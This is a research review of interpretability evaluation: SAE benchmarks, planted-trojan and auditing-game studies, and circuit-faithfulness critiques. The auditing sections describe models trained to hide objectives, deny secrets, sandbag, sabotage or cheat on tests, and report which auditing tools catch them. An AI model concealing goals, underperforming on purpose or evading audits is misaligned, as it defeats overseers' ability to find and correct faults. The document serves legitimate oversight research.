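Chanin found the 113-dataset probing test the most reliable overall. Its scores hardly changed between reruns, rose steadily during training and separated the four very different SAEs better than any other test except the reconstruction measures. He attributes this to the large number of datasets (the original version has five) and more careful training of the classifiers.

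The version that uses real text cannot be checked against the artificial dictionary, so the evidence that it measures the right thing comes from the simpler artificial probing tasks. Those tasks were too easy to separate good SAEs from one another. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also found a larger problem, which is that some tests cannot detect a faulty decoder. He shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each latent fired at the same times as before but pointed in some other latent's direction. Anyone who steered the model with this SAE would get the wrong concept. Its score on the 113-dataset probing test stayed at 0.881, and its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because neither test uses the decoder. Three other tests did detect the fault. RAVEL fell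 from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP, the two tests that Chanin advises against, fell to about zero.

He also replaced the encoder and decoder with random weights, keeping the L0 about the same. This random SAE still scored 0.745 on the 113-dataset test and 0.694 on automated interpretability. A judge could get close to 0.694 by always predicting that a latent won't fire, since 10 of the 14 texts are random ones that usually don't activate it. A score of 0.79 on automated interpretability is only about 0.1 higher than the random SAE's score.

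## Can interpretability tools find a behaviour planted in a model?

Researchers can test whether a tool helps people discover something new about a model by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking someone who doesn't know about the behaviour to find it. The tool does well if people find the behaviour more often with it than without it. SAEBench measures the properties of a dictionary but doesn't test whether it helps people make such discoveries. InterpBench also specifies which component of a model carries out each step, whereas here researchers choose only what the model does, so the mechanism may remain unknown. Because an investigator can find the behaviour without understanding the mechanism, the test measures how useful a tool is, not whether it explains the model's computation.

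### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 *trojans* in an image classifier. A trojan is a learned link between a specific trigger in the input and a wrong output. Four of the triggers were ordinary objects, such as a fork, four were small patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley emoji, and four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as a jellybean texture. For the fork trojan, the team relabelled training photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada". The trained network then labelled photographs with forks as cicadas 31% of the time.

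The team first tried 16 saliency methods on pictures that contained a patch. This made the task easy, since someone who already has such pictures could look at what the network does with them. Even so, most methods located the patch little or no better than an edge detector did.

They then tried nine *feature synthesis* methods, which construct images that push the network towards a chosen label and need no examples of the trigger. The team showed people ten images from one method and asked which of eight possible triggers the images pointed to. Each method was tested on 100 people, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and with the best single method people chose correctly 49% of the time. No method worked for the style triggers. One approach was to find the inner neurons that most increased the wrong label and visualise what excites them,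 which is close to how Olah and colleagues studied circuits. It worked less well than visualising the output neuron for the label, probably because the inner neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger.

### The SaTML competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest based on this benchmark, held at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record with a new method, and could also try to identify four more triggers, all ordinary objects, that the organisers kept secret. The contest therefore had hidden answers and a referee who knew them, as Donoho's common task requires.

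It drew five entries. *Trojan Horse Hunt* was a later contest about forecasting models. Its report, *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), mentions a 2022 trojan detection contest that drew up to 18 teams, which the report describes as very few.

One entry, an improved version of an image generator from the original study, set a new record. All five entries identified the spoon trigger, four identified the chair, three identified the carrot, and three identified the potted plant. The two entries that identified all four compared the trojaned network with a normal one. One of them, by Angus Nicolson, listed the concepts that affected a label in the trojaned network but not in an ordinary network trained on the same kind of photographs. Having a normal network to compare with narrows the search a great deal, but someone looking for an accidental fault usually has no faultless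 copy. The style triggers remained too hard for every method.

A planted trigger may not be the only input that produces the planted behaviour. In a 2023 contest, entrants received language models with planted trojans and had to find the input text that set off a given output. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that finding some text that produced the output was much easier than recovering the text the organisers had planted. The unintended triggers are real properties of the model, but a score based on the planted text counts them as failures.

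### Auditing games

With language models, researchers can plant something more complicated than a trigger. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then ran an *auditing game*, in which four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Techniques in the game included SAEs and *user persona sampling*, which gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

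Four teams are too few to show which tool made the difference, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids both problems by giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were both key to winning. However, the researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on other models.

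### Looking inside or asking questions

An investigator can also find a planted behaviour by talking to the model. *White-box* tools use a model's activations or weights, while *black-box* tools use only its inputs and outputs. A white-box tool is worth the extra effort only if it finds things an investigator wouldn't find by asking the model good questions.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. One model answered every question as if the user were a woman, but claimed to have no information about the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. SAEs helped, and so did the *logit lens*, which converts the activations in a middle layer into words as if they came from the last layer. But black-box methods did better, and the best were user persona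 sampling and *prefilling*, in which the investigator writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. These succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret. The team suggests that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret.

AuditBench is a larger test of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated the models. It could chat with the model and,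 in most of the 13 set-ups, use one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with help | 58.0% |
| Chat and user persona sampling, with help | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with help | 51.6% |
| Chat and any of these three, without help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
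| Chat and honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. "With help" means another language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Honesty steering is meant to make the model more honest.

The results for white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the model. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

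The comparison somewhat favours the black-box tools. The helper model could tailor its prompts to the agent's hints, while the SAEs, the logit lens and a third white-box tool, the activation oracle, only covered activations from 50 general prompts. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The agent could still follow up a clue from the activations by chatting, and occasionally this worked well. On one model with planted scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, which showed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with prefilling and a helper.

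### Good evidence that doesn't help

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. They found that tools which passed this check did not always help the agent, a problem they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons for it:

- The agent may not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without help, the agent never tried it.
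- A noisy tool can distract the agent. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.
- The agent may not see what the evidence means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAEs showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

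A more capable agent might avoid some of these mistakes. Pando, another 2026 benchmark, largely removes the first problem by passing the tool's output directly to the language model that has to use it.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car using up to four of the car's ten listed attributes. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation that cited other attributes, and some to give no explanation. GPT-5.1 had to infer a model's rule from ten of its decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. Another language model then used the inferred rule to predict further decisions.

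When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave a false explanation or none, tools based on gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. RelP, which had done well on MIB's circuit track, performed best. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients reflected which attributes affected the decision, while the other tools' output mostly reflected which attributes were in the prompt and what their values were. Activation patching was meant to test this difference between a concept being present in the activations and the model using it.

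### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Casper and colleagues raised it about their own trojans, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output. In language models, researchers usually plant a behaviour by training on a small amount of very similar text, which can leave traces in the activations even when the model is processing unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an earlier version of their study, where one kind of model had to give hints about a secret word and the white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the word. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

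Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched real conversations for surprising answers and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, the language model Gemma was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the function's output range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Another agent then predicted whether a given edit would change an answer. Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions, even with stronger prompts or either of two other predictor models.

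The team's explanation is that a planted secret stands out in the activations. If the concept "gold" is active and nobody has mentioned gold, it is probably the secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools' output typically mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but when the output of the tool that writes descriptions mentioned both, it stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats making such tools clearly useful to agents as an open problem.

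This is good evidence that success on planted behaviours doesn't carry over to every natural one. It is weaker evidence that planting alone explains the difference in results, because the task also changed. In an auditing game the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, while here the agent knew the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't allow activation patching or steering, which would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

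In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied only how they planted the behaviour. (Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a *model organism*.) They used three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, and seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often with every method. Activation oracles still found the behaviour far more easily in some models than in others. The hardest models to read included those in which the team had added the behaviour during one stage of the original training, which is closer to how a behaviour might develop naturally.

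The behaviour was also hard to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with its original version, as the two most successful SaTML entrants had done with their networks. Adding unrelated text to the training data, the remedy Cywiński and colleagues had used, did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

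Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that the training often damages the model, for instance by making it repeat itself in ordinary conversation. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski's models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They saw a similar pattern in medical models with planted biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. If this holds generally, a natural behaviour in an undamaged model could in some respects be easier to find than a planted one. The evidence so far is a correlation across small sets of models, and it is clearest for the logit lens.

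Detection also depends on how hard the planters try to hide the behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team trained some models to deliberately underperform on tests and others to behave oddly but harmlessly. The investigating team classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could also train them. Simple classifiers on the activations were more promising than questioning the models, but they gave false alarms. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained to underperform may be harder to catch than models that come to underperform by accident. In contrast, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test with three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working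 with an auditing agent identified all three and accused neither of the two harmless models.

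## Does a high score show that the real mechanism was found?

When researchers find a circuit with high faithfulness, they often call it the mechanism behind the behaviour. The step from "this circuit keeps the behaviour" to "this is how the model does it" depends on four assumptions:

- No other circuit would keep the behaviour equally well.
- The score would have been low if the network had no mechanism to find.
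- The search would return much the same circuit after small changes to the inputs or the procedure.
- Of two circuits, the one with the higher score is closer to what the model does.

Work from 2025 and 2026 found settings in which each of these fails.

### How many circuits fit the same network?

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

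The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of the inputs A and B is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Explaining the network fully means identifying which combination it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

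The team searched from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to circuits. In the first search, they ran every possible subnetwork alone and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, so that every neuron's value followed from the gates feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, they took two candidate algorithms, each a combination of logic gates, and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

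Not all of these explanations seriously conflict, because the count of 85 includes a circuit and the same circuit with a spare connection separately. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one. The two algorithms do conflict, because they use different intermediate steps and both passed the interchange test perfectly.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left the network with less spare capacity. Language models are far larger but also do far more tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger in them. The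 team couldn't enumerate the circuits of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example of different circuits getting the same perfect score. An input is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets either unit to 0, the other still produces the right output. A alone, B alone, and both together are therefore all perfectly faithful circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and any choice between them is arbitrary because the two units are identical.

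An interchange intervention does tell these circuits apart. Suppose the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the value it would have on the other input. The network now outputs 1, but the circuit "B" predicts 0 because it doesn't contain A. Only "A and B" predicts the result of every such intervention. The intervention to try is obvious in this example, but in a large network a backup may work on only some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention would expose it.

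### What would a random network score?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out places in the brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for testing so many places that some would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the name "dead salmon" for any method that returns an explanation for a network known to contain no relevant mechanism. One example is the set of non-linear maps from Sutter, Minder and colleagues, which reached a perfect IIA on random networks.

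Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for the same problem in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the original embeddings, the vectors that initially represent each token, and others had random embeddings too. In another control, each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so the model's input did not show when a token was repeated.

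They then measured automated interpretability, or how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires, for 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random copies scored lower than the trained network. Earlier work had also found a difference between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess. The score therefore carries some information, but it separates trained from random networks least well in the larger models.

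The latents from random networks mostly fired on one token or a few. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on, say, the word "river". That latent is easy to describe, so it deserves a high score. The score just doesn't show that the network learned anything. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, which did not happen in the random ones. Heap and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how abstract the latents are, in addition to how well a description fits them. (Chanin's audit had a different control, a random SAE on a trained model.)

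*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised versions of it, then computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

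The paper tests linear probes by comparing each model with 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT were much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat probes on the random versions.

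A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The embeddings of the place names already explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers preserved or slightly improved it. By the final layers, the trained model was significantly better than the one with random layers, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

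These results mean that a successful probe is poor evidence that BERT computed information about sentiment, since much of that information is already in the words. They don't mean that BERT lacks the information. Outscoring random networks is also a low bar, as the paper says. For a task such as IOI, almost any circuit that works in a trained model will outscore every circuit in a random one, because the random model can't do the task. The test also wouldn't help choose among the 85 XOR circuits.

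### Does the same circuit come back?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests circuits for two properties. A circuit is *consistent* if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and *specific* if disabling it hurts that task more than disabling another task's circuit would. The paper covers six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, and five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

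For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLPs. These are the results with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that had done well on MIB:

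| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger components recur, but for nearly every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, belonged to all six circuits. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but different examples of the task involve different neurons. SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. A second attribution method, RelP, gave the same overall pattern.

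However, the two methods found different circuits. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either, so 1 means the circuits are identical and 0 means they share nothing. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits made of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each circuit is the mechanism for its task.

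*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task the same and varied only the words. The model reads five random words, then a sixth, then ten others, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture. The team ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, with fresh words each time, and got 75 circuits.

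In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different bands 0.366. Repeating the search with new words from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. But the differences mostly didn't matter for performance:

- On words from another run in the same band, circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate as on words from their own run.
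- Edges found for only one condition improved accuracy on the others by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In all but the smallest model, edges found for at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover about 99% of the full circuit's performance.

The paper concludes that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation. To check that its tests could detect different computations, the team trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given another. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and the memorised answers on MLPs. The circuits for these two rules overlapped by only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

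This control makes the main result much more convincing, but "interchangeable" is too strong for Pythia-1.4b. Its circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of the more common words right, while its circuits for more common words got only 71.7% of the rarer words right. The paper attributes this to the second group being smaller. When the team swapped the entire residual stream at the last position between bands, the answer followed the swap at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures come from late layers, where the activation may already contain the finished answer. The swap could therefore succeed even if the model had reached the answer in two different ways.

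Overlap scores can also mislead in the other direction. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logic proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. When they selected the ten most important attention heads in each circuit, the overlap was 0.666, which suggests that the models share much of their circuit.

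But many heads had the same score, and the selection rule took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick heads with the same numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. The low overlap doesn't show that the models solve the proofs differently, since head 7 may do different things in two separately trained networks.

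Some of their other findings were stable. The ranking of training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. For proofs that combine two rules, they also disabled the parts of the circuits that did not appear in the circuits for either rule alone. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%.

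That seems to contradict Li and Subramani, who found that disabling the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks just as much (addition was the exception). The size of the parts probably explains the difference, since Sheng and Fu disabled neurons and single channels of attention heads, and Li and Subramani also found that neurons were task-specific.

The disagreement over consistency is harder to resolve. Li and Subramani take the low reuse of neurons as a sign that a neuron circuit doesn't describe the task as a whole. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers another reading, that different parts do the same job and the circuit search picks among them. Counting recurring neurons can't distinguish the two readings. That would require testing whether the neurons found for one example also work for another.

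### Is the higher-scoring circuit the better one?

All of these circuits came from searches that use some measure of a component's effect on the output. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness can identify the better of two circuits that a researcher already has. They always compared circuits of the same size, and scored each one twice:

1. On 100 prompts, they measured its faithfulness, using the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.
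2. On 100 new prompts, they counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model. Here the parts outside the circuit always took their values from other prompts.

They call a pair *misranked* if the circuit with higher faithfulness gives the model's answer less often. To rule out any influence from a search method, they first made the candidates by editing known circuits, replacing between one component and 75% of each circuit with parts from outside it. The table shows how often two of these edited circuits were misranked, depending on what replaced the rest of the model in the faithfulness score:

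| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench models | 0.7% to 16.3% | 1.1% to 21.6% | 8.4% to 70.2% |

Some of the ranking errors were large. In the misranked Greater-Than pairs scored with zeros, the circuit with higher faithfulness was about 26 percentage points worse on the new prompts. Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits that ACDC, EAP-IG and two other search methods had found for the first four tasks. Depending on the method, between 13.2% and 24.4% of these pairs were misranked, even when they were scored with values from other prompts.

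Their explanation is *context distortion*. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so they operate under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. A circuit can get a high score because it works well with the replacement values. The team selected 100 persistent misrankings and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the intact model's signals. Because these were selected cases, they show that distortion contributes to the problem but not how often it is the cause.

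The second test also replaces the rest of the model, but with values from other prompts, so "better" here means better under that kind of replacement. The high rates for zeros therefore arise partly because two kinds of ablation give different results, as Miller and colleagues had already documented. The two scores also measure different things. Geng and colleagues point out that a small change in probabilities can flip an answer, while a larger one may leave it unchanged.

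The InterpBench models come closest to testing whether a method recovered the mechanism, because their circuits are known. Geng and colleagues compared known circuits with edited copies. When they replaced activations with values from other prompts (an interchange intervention), at most 9.3% of the pairs were misranked in any model, and those mistakes averaged no more than 0.34 percentage points. When they used zeros instead, up to 77% of the pairs were misranked, but this was not a fair test because training had fixed the models' circuits only with respect to interchange interventions.

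Faithfulness scores could thus be used to tell known circuits from edited copies fairly well when the ablation matched the way researchers had built the circuits. But edited copies may be easy to reject. EAP-IG-inputs had a higher faithfulness score (CPR) than plain attribution patching in ordinary language models, but it ranked lower on MIB's known IOI circuit.

### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

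One reply is that two circuits may describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. "Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other" could be a correct account of a model even if several sets of heads can carry it out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives good evidence for this. In Pythia-1.4b, the part of the circuit shared by every condition included all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the word to be copied. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend diffusely or to the start of the text.

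The reply doesn't work for the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations at different levels can coexist, so they held the level of description fixed. Their competing algorithms have different intermediate steps at the same level.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. The test alters a copy of one model, changing only parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then compares the copy's activations with those of the original and the second model. If all three use the same algorithm, the copy's activations should be closer to the original's than to the second model's about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and falls to 0 if the copy is always closer to the same model.

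The score was calibrated on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Six programs were written for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and the technique behind InterpBench was used to make 100 transformers for each. Pairs of models running the same program had high scores. Pairs running different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. On the IOI task, pairs of Pythia models averaged 0.73, pairs of GPT-2 models averaged 0.92, and pairs with one model from each family averaged 0.13. Earlier studies had also found different IOI circuits in the two families.

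The method would be a better basis than overlap for saying that two circuits are the same. But for GPT-2 and Pythia, it relied on published circuits to decide which parts were safe to change. If those circuits are incomplete, some of the changes may have altered the algorithm.

A more practical reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one if it predicts and controls what the model does. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. Whether such an explanation is good enough depends on the purpose. For example, if someone thought the name mover heads in GPT-2 small were the whole mechanism and disabled them to stop the behaviour, they would fail because backup heads take over.

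A benchmark can also rank methods without proving that any one circuit is correct. In the study by Geng and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the pairs from search methods were misranked. If those errors are random, averaging over many tasks should still identify the better method. Averaging does not remove errors that consistently favour one kind of method, such as CPR's bias towards circuits that overshoot the full model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even a benchmark of practical usefulness needs a comparison with random networks and an estimate of its uncertainty.

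### Controls

The same papers used or proposed these checks:

| Check | What it can expose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method on random, partly randomised or partly trained networks, or with shuffled labels | Scores that don't depend on what the network learned | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Heap and colleagues |
| Report every explanation that fits equally well, and how results vary with data and random seed | Rival explanations | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
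| Repeat the search at least three times and keep the edges that most runs find | Edges that one run picked by accident | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
| Test each circuit on the inputs used to find the others | Circuits that look different but do the same job | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
| Disable other tasks' circuits, and random sets of parts of the same size | Parts that every task needs | Li and Subramani |
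| State the rule for breaking ties, and compare overlap with a random baseline | Overlap that comes from the procedure | Sheng and Fu |
| Compare circuits of equal size on new prompts | High scores for circuits that reproduce the model's answers less well | Geng and colleagues |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components. In Pythia-1.4b, keeping every connection raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

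*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because that work is meant to produce hypotheses. It argues that all other work can meet them with little extra compute. Several of the random controls need no retraining and at most one extra run of the model. Repeated circuit searches take more compute. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours, on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

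## Did shared tests bring more researchers to the problem?

Circuit research looked like a small community. Arthur Conmy, for example, worked on both the IOI circuit and ACDC. One argument for shared tests is that they let outsiders contribute without first joining such a community, because anyone can download the data, try a method and compare their score with everyone else's.

There is good evidence that people kept using the benchmarks well after launch, but little evidence that new groups appeared or that entries came from outside the benchmark creators' own circle. We would expect to see all three if shared tests had brought more researchers to the problem.

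### Who entered the 2025 shared task

The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 competition on MIB at the BlackboxNLP workshop. Arad and colleagues count four teams and ten methods, and describe the number of submissions as relatively small. Their author lists overlap with one another and with MIB's:

| Entry | Track | Authors | Of these, authors of MIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondorf and colleagues | circuits | 9 | 0 |
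| Hirlimann and colleagues | causal variables | 9 | 0 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | circuits | 7 | 4 |
| Brunello and colleagues | circuits | 4 | 0 |

Mondorf's and Hirlimann's teams shared eight authors, so they were essentially one group, from LMU Munich. That group supplied five of the ten methods and the only entry in the causal-variable track. Nikankin's team came from the Technion in Israel. Two of its members, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, had worked on MIB, helped organise the workshop and co-wrote the report on the competition. In total, 21 people entered, slightly fewer than the 23 who wrote the MIB paper.

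Still, 17 of the 21 had not worked on MIB. A Munich group from outside MIB used the public data to get the best CPR scores, beating a team that included four MIB authors, which fits the argument for shared tests. But the author lists don't show how many of the 17 were new to interpretability, and some may have worked on circuits for years.

Two entrants also belonged to the committee that scored the entries, whereas in Donoho's account of the common task, the referee doesn't compete. Nothing suggests that this helped them, and the scoring was automatic. Keeping the two roles separate would be easier in a larger field.

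### Why so few teams entered

The low turnout may have had more to do with the competition than with the benchmark. MIB appeared in April 2025, the call for entries followed on 14 May, and results were due on 1 August. A group with no experience of circuits would have had eleven weeks to learn the methods and improve on them. The call, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, invited researchers who worked on circuit discovery, attribution, sparse coding and related techniques, so it mainly addressed people already in the field. It offered a place on the leaderboard and the chance to write a four-page report, but mentioned no prize.

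Entering the circuit track was fairly easy. A team could upload one file of importance scores for each model and task, use the organisers' code, and skip some of the models. The causal-variable track required trained maps from activations to features and back, plus scripts specifying how and where the server should apply them. This extra work may be one reason that track drew only one team.

Limited computing power probably restricted what teams submitted more than it kept them from entering. The Munich group's circuit entry covered only the three required combinations, all on the two smallest language models. No published entry includes results on the hard ARC science questions. Arad and colleagues suggest that teams may have lacked memory, time or access to GPUs before the deadline.

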